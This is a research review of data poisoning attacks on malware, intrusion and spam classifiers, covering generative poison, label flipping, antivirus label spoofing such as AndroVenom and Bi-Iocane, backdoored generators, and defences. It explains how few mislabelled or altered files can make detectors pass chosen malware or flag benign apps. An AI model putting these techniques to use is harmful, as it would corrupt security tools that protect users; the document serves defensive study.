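An attacker may not need many poisoned samples. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* that they implanted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data. Their detectors, which judge summaries of network connections, still performed almost normally on clean traffic. In a corpus of ten million connections, 0.001% is 100 records, which an attacker could produce without a generative model.

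A generator is more useful to an attacker who lacks examples of some class. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), members of a federated system hold only some of the digits. The attacker uses a conditional GAN, which produces samples of a requested class, to generate the missing digits, and gives them wrong labels. An attacker who needs malware samples can more easily download a public corpus. A generator would help more with internal network traffic, which organisations seldom publish.

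### Variety

Poison made from one template, like the VirusTotal variants, is easy to find. More varied samples would survive a filter for near-duplicates more often.

A GAN's output may lack variety because GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. Pesidious had a similar problem, though nobody has shown that its GAN was responsible. In 332 cases in one set and 2,143 in the other, it returned the same file for different inputs. It also returned 502 files unchanged. The dataset's makers replaced these files before publication, but a careless attacker might have uploaded them all.

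Research on federated learning directly tests variety, although it measures the resulting models and not the samples. To test a new defence, *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces VagueGAN, which adds harmful noise to otherwise plausible samples. The defence exploits the fact that models trained on GAN output behave too consistently, which a coordinator can detect by watching each member's contributions over time.

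*PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model instead of the GAN, because its random steps produce less uniform samples. The simulation had 100 devices training a shared image classifier over 200 rounds, with 20 chosen at random each round. Between 5% and 30% of the devices were malicious and replaced all their data with generated poison. If every device holds the same amount of data, the total poisoning ratio falls in the same range.

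Sun and colleagues compared their diffusion-generated poison with reversed labels, several kinds of added noise and two GAN methods, and tested the attacks against eleven defences. They report that diffusion poison lowered the shared model's accuracy more than the others and left fewer statistical anomalies. The comparison with reversed labels and added noise matters because both are easy to produce without a generative model. The results support an advantage for diffusion poison in indiscriminate attacks on shared image classifiers. The researchers also used a dataset from wireless networks, but nobody seems to have run a similar comparison on malware.

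### Resemblance to real data

Muñoz-González and colleagues compared their generator with label flipping, and this comparison is the most relevant to the claim. They expected plain label flipping to do more damage when the defender uses no filter, but considered that comparison unfair because flipped labels are easier to detect. They therefore built a version meant to be harder to detect, which flips labels only on images that already look somewhat like the other class.

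The generator did more damage than this baseline when the outlier filter was in place. It also gave the attacker finer control, because it increased one kind of error while label flipping increased both. The generator's advantage therefore depends on the defence, and an attacker has little reason to build a GAN if the defender trains on all the data without filtering it.

For every α of at least 0.1, the filter rejected a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine images. The generator had learned to avoid unusual examples, but some genuine digits are unusual. On malware data, the equivalent error would be to throw out rare but legitimate software and keep the poison.

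In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) pursue resemblance in targeted attacks on federated classifiers for industrial images. Their conditional GAN generates images of one class already labelled as another. They report an average attack success rate 83.97% higher than the baseline methods, with a drop of less than 8.87% in accuracy on the main task. A drop near that limit would be hard to hide, as it is about as large as the one in the invented example of indiscriminate poisoning.

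Giving a real malicious program a false "benign" label is a simple and unusually strong alternative to generating malware samples. The program's features are perfectly realistic, and only their pairing with the label is odd. A generative model can make that pairing less odd, for instance by producing samples near the boundary between the classes, but it cannot make the features more realistic than those of a real file. The harm that lightly altered malware did in the retraining experiment by Dolejš and colleagues is weak evidence that extra effort on the samples isn't always worthwhile.

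### Skill and cost

The oldest useful comparison concerns evasion rather than poisoning, but it tests whether a trained program chooses alterations better than chance. Gym-malware, a reinforcement-learning tool from 2018, altered 200 malware files it had not been trained on. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, the trained program evaded its target detector in 10% to 24% of cases, depending on the dataset, which was about two percentage points better than random changes.

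On VirusTotal, random changes evaded detection better than the trained program did. In one dataset, a median of 54 out of 65 antivirus products flagged a file before any changes. The trained program reduced the median to 26, and random changes reduced it to 16. The program had apparently learned the quirks of one detector, which didn't carry over to others.

A later tool, AMG, shows a similar pattern. Its trained version evaded the EMBER classifier 53.84% of the time but commercial products only 2.31% of the time on average. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports 11.65% for random changes against commercial products and calls the results comparable. They aren't, so one of the figures may be a mistake. The paper still used AMG's random mode for its own dataset because that mode had evaded commercial products better.

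Learned choices can evidently beat some simpler methods, so this history shouldn't be overgeneralized. The developers of a newer reinforcement-learning tool report that it evaded two commercial products in 92.63% and 98.52% of cases, compared with 17.33% and 14.93% for a tool based on genetic search. However, these figures measure evasion, not how much damage the files would do in a training set, where the label matters at least as much as the alterations.

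The broader argument about skill comes from surveys. In *Impacts and Risk of Generative AI Technology on Cyber Defense*, Neupane, Fernandez and colleagues (2023) argue that language models reduce the labour of attacks and let attackers work at a larger scale. They cite the security company Darktrace, which reported a 135% increase in spam with markedly better English between January and February 2023. The better English could come from language models, but it doesn't prove that attackers used them. The example also concerns messages meant to fool people, and it doesn't measure the cost or success of a poisoning attack.

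Using a GAN or diffusion model may well make the attack more demanding, because the attacker needs data to train the generator, computing power, and enough knowledge of the target to build a stand-in for it. Sun and colleagues designed their method to need fewer denoising steps because the usual number would burden small devices. Reversing labels requires none of these, although the attacker still needs some way to control or influence the labels.

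Mutation tools also take skill to use. Building the malware dataset meant repairing outdated software, fixing bugs and restarting programs that froze, and the researchers never checked whether the altered malware still worked. Language models that write code could probably make these repairs much easier today. Generative AI could plausibly contribute by helping someone run an existing attack, and that help would leave no trace in the poisoned samples. A fair test would have people with equal experience prepare the same attack with and without it.

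### Intrusion, phishing and spam data

Little published work from 2025 and 2026 seems to use generative models to poison these kinds of security training data. Several preprints describe similar work, and security companies may have unpublished results. The best-documented recent experiments on malware rely mainly on mutation tools, and mislabelled mutated files can seriously harm malware classifiers.

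Researchers have poisoned intrusion detectors with methods simpler than generative models. *WeiDetect* (2025) studies federated intrusion detection in which malicious members target chosen classes by flipping labels or injecting altered traffic samples. Spelter and colleagues report successful attacks at very small poisoning ratios and don't attribute that success to a generative model.

Generated traffic appears more often in evasion research. In *IDSGAN*, Lin, Shi and Xue (2018) used a GAN to disguise malicious traffic from detectors that the attacker cannot inspect. They altered only features that the attack didn't depend on, which is one way to avoid samples that could never exist. *NetDiffuser* (2026) uses a diffusion model for the same purpose. The survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also describes defensive uses of diffusion models,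 such as adding examples of rare attacks to a training set. Traffic made for evasion could also poison training data through automatic labelling, but showing this would take a separate experiment.

In spam research, language models have been the targets of poisoning. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) built spam filters from the language models GPT-2 and BERT and trained them on three collections of emails and text messages. They found the filters vulnerable to data poisoning but don't describe the poison as machine-written.

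Generated email would have to improve on older attacks that were already effective. Ramirez and colleagues describe one in which spammers used a blacklisted address to send messages that resembled legitimate mail. The filter labelled the messages as spam because of the address and then learned from their harmless content. In another experiment, reversing selected labels in a spam dataset multiplied the classification error by 4.5, though the attacker needed complete knowledge of the training data and the model. A language model could write more convincing messages for the blacklist attack, but copies of real mail might work just as well. To find out, a study would have to plant equal numbers of both in the same filter's training data.

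Generative poisoning has been studied most in federated image classifiers, probably because a malicious member can put any samples and labels it likes into its own training set. It doesn't need to produce a working program, obtain an antivirus verdict or get a sample into a public feed. An outsider who wants to poison a malware corpus has to do all three, and a better generator removes few of these obstacles.

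Attackers can also poison the generator itself. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describes a diffusion model with a hidden backdoor that plants a trigger in the images it produces. Image classifiers trained on its output, including one for traffic signs, then learn to misclassify inputs that contain the trigger. A security team that downloads a network traffic generator to produce more examples of a rare attack class would face the same kind of risk, because a backdoored generator would poison the team's synthetic data without the attacker having to upload any samples.

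## When does a generated sample damage a malware classifier, and when does it improve it?

Whether a generated sample damages or improves a malware classifier depends mostly on its label. Training on an altered copy of a malicious program helps the classifier catch similar files if the copy is labeled "malicious", but makes it more likely to let them through if the copy is labeled "benign". Two experiments from the Czech Technical University in Prague, both from May 2026, measured how large these effects can be. They share an author, Martin Jureček, and both use gradient-boosted decision trees, so they confirm each other less strongly than unrelated studies would.

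### Wrong labels on ordinary files

Wrong labels can damage a classifier even without a generator. Aryal and colleagues tested label flipping on a public collection of 216,352 Windows files, of which they used 85% for training. Reversing 10% of the training labels at random made about 18,400 of them wrong.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each file the majority label of the training files most like it. Its test accuracy fell from 97.4% to 86.6%, and to 82.2% when 20% of the labels were reversed. The accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, fell from 92.3% to 83.3% and then to 77.6%. A defender who tests each retrained model would notice losses of this size.

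The study's other results are harder to use. Aryal and colleagues conclude that every model got worse, but the test accuracy of one small neural network rose from 71.9% to 83.3% when 10% of the labels were reversed. Several of the clean models had overfitted, or partly memorised the training files. The clean decision tree scored 99.96% on those files but 59.7% on new ones, and labelling every new file malicious would have scored about 65%. The recall figures also seem to describe benign files, despite the study's own definition. If the tree's recall of 59.9% and precision of 44.5% (the share of its alarms that are correct) referred to malware, the tree would have wrongly flagged more benign files than the test set contains.

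An experiment on images shows the main pattern more clearly. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), label flipping at a 20% rate reduced logistic regression's accuracy on handwritten digits by 7.05 percentage points. The accuracy of a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, fell by at most 0.75 points.

The same percentage of reversed labels can also mean very different numbers of files. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) applies the same percentage to each of seven malware families, which have between 53 and 4,360 samples. At 10%, that is about five wrong labels in the smallest family and more than 400 in the largest.

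### The same generated files under two labels

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček added altered malware to a training set. They varied the share of generated files in the training data (nine values from 0.1% to 20%) and the fraction of those files labeled "benign" (eleven values from none to all), which gave 99 classifiers for each of two datasets. One dataset sorts its malware by family and the other by type, such as trojan or spyware, but all the classifiers only had to distinguish malicious files from benign ones.

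The researchers calculated F1 on unaltered files. They measured evasion separately, as the share of held-out generated malware that the classifier labeled benign.

On the family-labelled dataset, the clean classifier missed 26.1% of the generated malware. A classifier trained on data containing 0.5% mislabelled generated files missed 92.8%. Both had an F1 of 0.9960. The following table shows some of the tested mixtures for a training set of 10,000 files.

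| Generated files added | Labelled malicious (correct) | Labelled benign (wrong) | F1 on ordinary files | Generated malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.9960 | 26.1% |
| 50, all mislabelled | 0 | 50 | 0.9960 | 92.8% |
| 500, 10% mislabelled | 450 | 50 | 0.9960 | Generally under 26.1% |
| 500, 20% mislabelled | 400 | 100 | 0.9953 | Over 26.1% |
| 2,000, all mislabelled | 0 | 2,000 | 0.9913 | Over 26.1% |

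The second and third rows contain the same number of wrong labels but have opposite results. Every altered file the classifier learns from in the second row has a benign label, while in the third, nine correctly labelled examples outweigh each wrong one. A defender therefore needs to know how many correctly labelled files of the same kind the corpus contains, because the number of wrong labels alone is a poor guide to the damage.

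Mutation tools leave common traces that could let decision trees group altered files together. For example, the tools that produced 43% of the family-labelled files insert material from a small set of harmless programs. If every training file with such material is labelled benign, the trees can learn to treat the material as a sign of a benign file. Verdicts on unaltered malware would then hardly change, which would explain the stable F1.

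Earlier work found the same effect in other data. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes adding samples from one chosen group, all with the same wrong label. If the group is distinct enough, the model learns the wrong answer for it, and its predictions for other groups change little. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), plain label flipping within one cluster of census records reduced a classifier's accuracy on that cluster to 2.8%, with a poisoning ratio of at most 10.5%.

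A strict decision threshold could explain why 20% wrong labels did harm even though 80% were right. A classifier trained on a group of similar files should give them a malware score near 0.9 if 90% are labeled malicious, and near 0.8 if 80% are. Košťál and Jureček used a threshold between the two, 0.871, when they scored files with the ready-made EMBER classifier. If the retrained classifiers had a similar threshold, they would detect the 90% group and miss the 80% group.

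On the type-labelled dataset, adding generated samples still improved the classifier when 20% of the labels were wrong, and sometimes when 30% were. The clean classifier already missed 72.9% of the generated malware, so even fairly unreliable labels could improve it. For the same reason, poisoning could raise the evasion rate by at most 27.1 points.

### What a real labelling model would do

Košťál and Jureček designed the experiment to imitate a vendor that labels new files with an existing model. They chose the fraction of wrong labels themselves, but their clean classifiers give an idea of what it might be in practice. The family-labelled classifier would have marked about 26% of the generated malware as benign, and the type-labelled one about 73%. Both figures are in the range where the additions did harm.

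The resulting damage might still be smaller than in the experiment. A labelling model mislabels malicious files that resemble benign ones. If the vendor trains a similar model on those labels, many of the wrong labels will only preserve errors that the old model was already making. Assigning wrong labels to a set fraction of the files doesn't reproduce this pattern.

A better labelling model could reverse the outcome. The detector released with EMBER2024 caught 97.6% of the original family-labelled malware, compared with 42.1% for the older EMBER classifier, and the mutation tools had relatively little success against it. The newer detector would probably label most of these altered files correctly, and adding them to the training data would then make the next classifier stronger.

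### How much weight the family result can bear

The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% comes from an unusually narrow classifier. When Košťál and Jureček tested the family-labelled classifier on the type-labelled dataset, F1 was only 0.43 and recall 27.5%. The type-labelled classifier reached an F1 of 0.93 in the reverse test. They attribute the poor result to the low diversity of the family-labelled dataset, which covers few families and contains many similar files. An F1 of 0.9960 on such data partly reflects how closely the test files resemble the training files. A classifier trained on more varied malware might react differently to the same poison.

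They also split the data without regard to date, because they didn't know when each file had first appeared. This probably makes all the scores higher than they would be on future malware, though it matters less for comparisons between classifiers.

The researchers discovered the duplicate and unaltered files from Pesidious only after this experiment. Those files amount to about 0.9% of the final family-labelled dataset and 7.7% of the type-labelled one. If a duplicate lands in both the training pool and the evasion test, a mislabelled copy can make the attack look more effective than it was. Košťál and Jureček expect only a minor effect, which is convincing for the family result but less convincing for the type result.

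The evasion test contains only generated malware, made by the same tools as the poison, so it doesn't show whether the poisoned classifier would miss malware altered in another way. The classifier still detected most unaltered malware, so an attacker would have to alter each file before using it. Some of the altered files may also no longer work, in which case they would do no harm even if they evaded detection.

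### When recall on ordinary malware falls too

When Dolejš and colleagues simulated retraining, the most harmful poison cut recall on ordinary files by almost nine percentage points at a poisoning ratio of 2.85%. F1, calculated from their figures, fell from about 0.957 to 0.920. The F1 of Košťál and Jureček's family-labelled classifier fell by only 0.0014 at a ratio of 3%.

Much of that loss may come from the raised decision threshold, and the complete results allow a rough test. The rows of this table run from the lowest threshold to the highest.

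| Poison | Poisoning ratio | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.597 | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.9922 |
| Light, added sections | 5.81% | 0.674 | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.9927 |
| Light, both kinds of change | 5.24% | 0.678 | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.9927 |
| Heavy, both kinds | 6.73% | 0.700 | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.9922 |
| Medium, both kinds | 6.68% | 0.701 | 93.0% | 1.9% | 0.9924 |
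| Light, changed import lists | 2.85% | 0.794 | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.9918 |

ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Poisoning barely changed ROC AUC, and three of the five kinds of poison raised it slightly. Recall and false positives fell almost together as the threshold rose. Raising the clean detector's threshold would produce much the same pattern.

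A small amount of poison is enough to raise the threshold. Dolejš and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 0.5%, which allows 25 false positives in 10,000 training files if half are labelled benign. A poisoning ratio of 2.85% puts 285 malicious files among those labelled benign. If the defender sets the threshold on data containing such files, 25 high-scoring ones account for all the allowed false positives.

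The clean detector also missed its target false positive rate, reaching 3.2% on the final test files. The most heavily damaged detector came closer, at 0.9%. The comparison of 94.7% with 86.0% is therefore between a detector that allowed more false positives and one that allowed fewer.

However, a stable AUC doesn't prove that the detector was otherwise unharmed, because AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that would produce far too many false alarms for a real product. False positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. If the two detectors differ only in that region, the observed fall of 0.0004 corresponds to an average recall loss of four percentage points there. Part of the detector's lost recall probably comes from a shifted threshold, but some of it could be real damage at the low false positive rates a product needs. Dolejš and colleagues don't report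 the clean detector's recall at a false positive rate of 0.9%, which would show whether it is.

They suggest that the lightest changes did the most harm because they left the files closer to the boundary between the classes. Those changes also led the attacker's stand-in model to reclassify only 2.9% of the malicious files as benign, compared with 50.8% after the heaviest changes. The lightly altered files may simply have looked more like ordinary malware, so labeling them benign contradicted more of the genuine training data. If so, the most harmful poison in the experiment was very similar to label flipping.

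It would also limit the threat from automatic labelling, because a model that still recognises a file as malware won't give it the wrong label. The attacker would need another source of error, such as a mistaken verdict from antivirus engines. The damage depended on the wrong labels, though Dolejš and colleagues give no figures for their comparison with correct labels.

### Filtering the files before training

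The filter that Dolejš and colleagues tested admits a file only if three models agree. One model examines the file's byte distribution, another its text strings and libraries, and the third its structure.

Together, the three models stopped 95.6% of the heavily altered files. The structural model alone stopped 94.2%, compared with 25.0% and 18.4% for the other two, so almost all the protection came from one model. For the lightly altered files, which hurt recall most, the study plots how often the models agreed but gives no filtering rate in its tables. Dolejš and colleagues call changes to import lists "highly detectable" by structural models, but they also conclude that filters catch heavier changes easily and that attackers would prefer minimal changes for stealth. Without a filtering rate for the light changes, the 95.6% figure shouldn't be cited as protection against the attack that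 hurt recall most.

The files a filter misses can also matter. At a poisoning ratio of 6.73%, a training set of 10,000 contains 673 heavily altered files. A filter that stops 95.6% of them admits about 30, or roughly 0.3% of the set. Košťál and Jureček found significantly higher evasion at every ratio they tested, down to 0.1%, when all the generated files were mislabeled. Their data and measure of harm were different, so their result only suggests that the missed files could do harm. A detector retrained on the filtered data still needs to be tested on altered malware as well as ordinary files.

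### Correct labels as adversarial training

In adversarial training, the defender solves this problem:

min over w of the mean of [max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(x′, y, w)]

Here x is a training file, y is its correct label and w is the classifier's parameters. Δ(x) contains the altered versions of x that the defender considers possible, and L is the classifier's loss. The inner step searches Δ(x) for the version x′ with the highest loss, and the outer step trains the classifier on x′ with the original label y. Košťál and Jureček used a simpler method. They generated the files once and added them with correct labels, which generally reduced evasion on both datasets.

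The number of useful files depends on how strict the detector is, because a file that evades it at one threshold may be caught at another. The defence in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) therefore combines altered malware that evaded the detector at three false positive rates into one training set, which is larger and more varied than a set from any single threshold would have been.

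In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) test the benefit under tougher conditions. They hardened seven Android malware detectors over 15 rounds of attack and retraining, using files from a reinforcement-learning program. In the final test, the attacker had full access to the hardened detectors. Attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time on average with the program used in training, and 16.3% with a different tool, APG.

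Hardening the detectors with files from APG worked less well. APG still succeeded 35.6% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning program 62.4%. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since APG always makes the change that looks best at that moment, so it keeps using a small part of the available changes. Their own program tries more combinations while it learns, and the detectors learn from all of them.

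The better defence lowered the detectors' average F1 in the first month of testing from 80.4% to 74.8%. Over three years of later malware, it slightly raised a combined measure of F1, from 26.7 to 29.5, but detectors did poorly over this period with or without the defence.

The protection also depends on the attacker using modifications the detector was trained against. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors against half of the available modifications. An attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who could use all of them succeeded 91.3% of the time. Košťál and Jureček tested their hardened classifiers only on files from the tools that supplied the training samples, so the improvement they found could largely disappear against a new tool.

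## How can false labels come from trusted antivirus services?

Wrong labels caused most of the harm in the retraining experiments, but the experimenters assigned those labels themselves. An outsider who can only upload files has to get antivirus engines to assign wrong labels. Two studies from 2026, one on Android apps and one on Windows programs, show how this label spoofing can work. Both used software that alters existing files, without needing a generative model.

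### Why a small change can flip a label

An antivirus engine can base its verdict on a small part of a file. If it finds a signature, a pattern known from earlier malware, it flags the file whatever else the file contains. A learned detector combines evidence from the whole file. Write a(x) for the engine's verdict on a file x, and φ(x) for the row of features that the detector receives. The attacker wants an altered file x′ with these properties:

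a(x′) ≠ a(x), while φ(x′) ≈ φ(x)

A detector that trains on x′ learns to connect the features of x with the opposite label.

In the Windows study, getting a piece of malware past one engine meant altering only about nine bytes per million on average. In a file of a million bytes, that shifts the frequency of any byte value by at most 0.0009 percentage points.

A single wrong label rarely changes how the detector classifies a file, so the attacker adds variants of the target. Suppose 20 genuine training files resemble the target, all labelled malicious. If the attacker plants 100 near-copies labelled benign, only 17% of the files in that group have the right label, and the detector will probably classify the target as benign. The attacker doesn't need to alter the target, because its features already match those of the copies.

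The roughly 70 antivirus engines on VirusTotal use heuristics and machine learning as well as signatures, as Joyce and colleagues note, partly to catch malware that has changed enough to escape a signature. A small change to a malicious file will therefore get it past some engines and not others, and the effect on its label depends on how the dataset's builders combine the verdicts.

### Turning many verdicts into one label

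VirusTotal reports each engine's verdict on a file and leaves the overall judgment to the user. Most dataset builders set a threshold for how many engines must flag a file before they label it malicious. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Fifty of them treated a file as malicious if even one engine flagged it, and 104 checked the verdicts only once.

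To test such rules, Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows files every day for about a year. With a threshold of one engine, the labels of 41.6% of the files changed between benign and malicious at some point. With a threshold of two, only 3.1% did. The share rose again at very high thresholds and was 30.2% at 40 engines. A stable label can still be wrong. Low thresholds separated malware well from ordinary benign files, but less well from benign files that had been obfuscated, which legitimate developers do to protect their code.

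Recent Android datasets use fairly low thresholds. *MH-1M* (2025) recommends four detections, based on its makers' earlier tests. In *LAMDA* (2025), raising the threshold from four to 13 removed a large share of the malware and left samples that were easier to tell from benign apps. EMBER's rule of more than 40 detections has the same drawback, and *EMBERSim* (2023) found that the corpus's 2018 edition broadly follows it too.

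No single threshold for the number of antivirus detections works for all malware. *AndroTruth* (2025), which takes its samples from expert reports, includes one family in which more than 42 engines detect even the hardest samples, and another, Gigabud, in which some samples go undetected by every engine. A rule that labels files by counting detections would call those Gigabud samples benign even without an attack.

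### Harmless Android apps that look malicious

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, March 2026) presents AndroVenom, a method for getting harmless apps falsely labeled "malicious". It puts a small file that antivirus engines already know as malicious into a part of the app that common detectors ignore. The file never runs, so the app behaves as before. An engine that flags the file is correct, but the app gets a false label when a dataset builder treats that finding as a judgment on the whole app.

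The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged, by an average of 13 of 62 engines, with a standard deviation of two. The study's introduction gives an average of 20, which doesn't match this result. As a control, the researchers submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without the malicious file, and no engine flagged any of them. This sample is large enough to rule out the rebuilding as the cause. A threshold of four detections would label the altered apps malicious, while a threshold of 13 would exclude perhaps half of them.

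The verdicts also labeled each app with the malware family of the file inside it. An attacker could therefore choose which family a harmless app appears to belong to, which matters for classifiers trained to identify families.

To avoid contaminating other people's datasets, Lan and colleagues had VirusTotal delete the 160 apps, and they simulated the training attacks instead. They used about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious, and trained on 80%. To test general damage, they labeled randomly chosen benign apps as malicious without changing their features. This table shows recall at two permitted false positive rates, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

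| Detector | 0.1% false positives: clean | 1% poison | 20% poison | 1% false positives: clean | 1% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, Drebin features | 60.1% | 56.9% | 23.4% | 92.4% | 91.4% | 57.3% |
| Boosted trees, Drebin features | 85.2% | 83.9% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 91.3% |
| Neural network, Drebin features | 54.9% | 43.3% | 7.9% | 90.3% | 88.3% | 46.7% |
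| Random forest, MaMaDroid features | 60.0% | 56.4% | 40.8% | 85.8% | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Random forest, MalScan features | 67.8% | 66.0% | 56.2% | 88.4% | 88.5% | 81.6% |

Drebin features record permissions, function calls and network addresses. MaMaDroid and MalScan features describe how the functions in an app call one another.

Labelling benign apps malicious led to missed malware rather than false alarms here because the researchers held the false positive rate fixed. Benign apps score higher after the poisoning, so the threshold has to rise and recall falls, as in the retraining experiment by Dolejš and colleagues. When the researchers fixed recall at 95% instead, 20% poison raised the boosted trees' false positive rate from 0.6% to 3.0%.

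For most of the detectors, the results of Lan and colleagues don't support their claim that 1% poison is enough to make detectors unusable. At 1%, four of the five detectors lost less than four percentage points of recall at either setting. The neural network lost 11.6 points at the stricter setting, but its recall already varied by about 13.5 points from one split to another. Higher ratios are clearly harmful, but they require many files. The ratios refer to the whole training set, so 20% means 6,575 apps, or about 40% of all the benign ones.

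### False alarms about one chosen app

Causing a false alarm about a single app needed much less poison. Lan and colleagues targeted the TikTok app by adding variants of it, all labelled malicious, to the training set. At a false positive rate of 1%, adding five variants (0.015% of the training set) made four of the five detectors flag the genuine app in every run. The fifth, a neural network, flagged it in 80% of runs. Recall on other malware hardly changed.

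At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the results were much less consistent. Five variants succeeded in 90% of runs against one random forest and 80% against the other, but never against the boosted trees, which needed 500 variants for the attack to succeed in every run. The linear classifier never flagged the app, even with 1,000 variants. So an attacker who doesn't know how strict a product is can't tell whether five variants will be enough.

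These variants were rows of numbers rather than working apps, and each differed from TikTok's real features in one value. The researchers described how to build real apps with such differences, but they didn't put those apps through VirusTotal and then train on them. They also tested only one target. Results for a well-known app may not apply to others, since a vendor can add the developer's digital signature to a trusted list. Altering an app breaks its original signature, so the list would protect the genuine app but not the copies. Small developers are less likely to be on such a list.

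Lan and colleagues also tried a filter that compares each training file's label with those of its nearest neighbours. It did little against 100 variants because they are one another's neighbours. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs. The stricter setting sometimes stopped the attack, but it could also sharply reduce the detector's recall, which fell from 55.5% to 9.2% for the random forest with MaMaDroid features.

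The attack depends on the detector ignoring the part of the app that contains the malicious file. A detector that reads that part could learn to associate the malicious label with the file rather than the rest of the app. Lan and colleagues recommend adding resource files to the detector's features, which would make the attack harder without any change by the antivirus vendors.

### Windows files in both directions

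Yang and colleagues tried to remove this dependence with Bi-Iocane, a method that makes small changes to Windows programs and doesn't assume that the detector ignores any part of the file. The attacker needs to submit files to antivirus engines and see the verdicts, but doesn't need to know anything about the detector or its training data.

An attacker can alter malware so that antivirus engines pass it, or alter benign programs so that the engines flag them. Yang and colleagues call the first method "evasion", although its purpose is to poison the training data so that the detector later passes the original malware.

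The researchers installed 13 antivirus engines on their own computers. On average, 91% of the altered malware got past the engine it was made for, with rates between 83% and 99%. For benign programs, they found changes that worked on ten of the 13 engines. These changes succeeded 86% of the time on those ten, or 66% on average if the other three count as failures.

Getting past all 13 engines at once is harder. If the engines failed independently, the combined rate would be about 28%, the product of their individual rates. The real rate is probably higher, since malware that is easy to disguise from one engine may be easy to disguise from others. Yang and colleagues give rates only for individual engines, and they measured the poisoning on targets whose labels they had flipped.

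Their rule for combining the 13 verdicts counted a file as benign if no engine flagged it and as malicious if even one did. A false "benign" label is therefore hard to get, but a false "malicious" label is easy because it takes only one mistaken engine. Zhu and colleagues found this threshold of one engine to be the least stable of the low thresholds.

The researchers chose 30 malicious and 30 benign targets that all the detectors classified correctly before poisoning. For each target, they added between five and 100 altered copies to the training data and retrained eight detectors. The detectors used six kinds of features, including raw bytes, program structure and files turned into images. The table shows how often the retrained detectors misclassified the original targets as intended.

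| Poisoned files per target | Total poisoning ratio, as reported | Labels from Microsoft Defender | Labels from 13 engines | Malware passed (13 engines) | Benign programs flagged (13 engines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.220% | 64.58% | 56.25% | 54.17% | 58.33% |
| 10 | 0.404% | 79.79% | 70.42% | 69.58% | 71.25% |
| 25 | 0.955% | 90.63% | 82.08% | 83.73% | 80.42% |
| 50 | 1.874% | 94.79% | 83.33% | 85.41% | 81.25% |
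| 100 | 3.711% | 97.92% | 92.08% | 96.66% | 87.50% |

Using 13 engines instead of one slightly reduced the attack success rate at every step. One reason may be that a file altered to affect many engines differs more from the original, which weakens its influence on the target. Yang and colleagues suggest this explanation for the lower success with benign programs.

Some of the results behind the averages are erratic. With 13-engine labels, one detector that reads raw bytes misjudged 96.67% of the targets at 25 files per target, 70.00% at 50 and 86.67% at 100. More poison shouldn't make the attack weaker, so these swings are probably due to chance differences between training runs. They make small differences in the table hard to interpret, though the overall rise is clear.

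### What the 0.06% ratio means

In their summary, Yang and colleagues report 92.08% success with a poisoning budget of 0.06% per target, or about 100 files in a training set of 168,749. But the detectors that produced this result were trained on poisoned files for all 60 targets, which comes to about 6,000 files, or 3.4% of the enlarged training set. Yang and colleagues report 3.7%, which would mean roughly 6,500 files, and don't explain the difference.

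The per-target ratio estimates the effort needed to attack one program, while the total ratio shows how much poison was in the data when the researchers measured success. The 92.08% success rate may not hold for a training set with only 0.06% poison in total, because the poison for one target might also help or hinder attacks on others.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues poisoned the training data for one target at a time, first the WannaCry ransomware and then the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With 100 poisoned files, all eight detectors misjudged both targets. With five files and 13-engine labels, half the detectors passed WannaCry as harmless and three-quarters flagged the Kaspersky program as malicious. Two targets are too few to estimate a general success rate, but the test shows that the attack doesn't require thousands of poisoned files.

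The damage hardly appeared in ordinary test scores. The clean detectors had an average F1 of 97.43%, and in the worst setting this fell by 0.15 percentage points, or about 75 extra errors in a test set of 48,000 files. Each poisoned average covers all five amounts of poison, so it doesn't show the effect of the heaviest attack alone. Individual detectors varied more than the average. For example, one that reads sequences of program instructions had its F1 fall by 0.54 points in one setting but rise by 0.62 in another.

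### Six defences against Bi-Iocane

Yang and colleagues tested six existing defences against the heaviest attack. Five are meant to identify suspicious training files, and the researchers removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The sixth divides the training data into five parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. This approach can offer formal guarantees against small amounts of poisoned data.

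With labels from 13 antivirus engines, the attack succeeded between 82.14% and 86.67% of the time on average, compared with 92.08% without a defence. With labels from Microsoft Defender, it succeeded between 88.54% and 93.13% of the time. Some of the 13-engine averages differ by up to 1.5 percentage points from those implied by the individual detectors' results, too little to affect the overall result.

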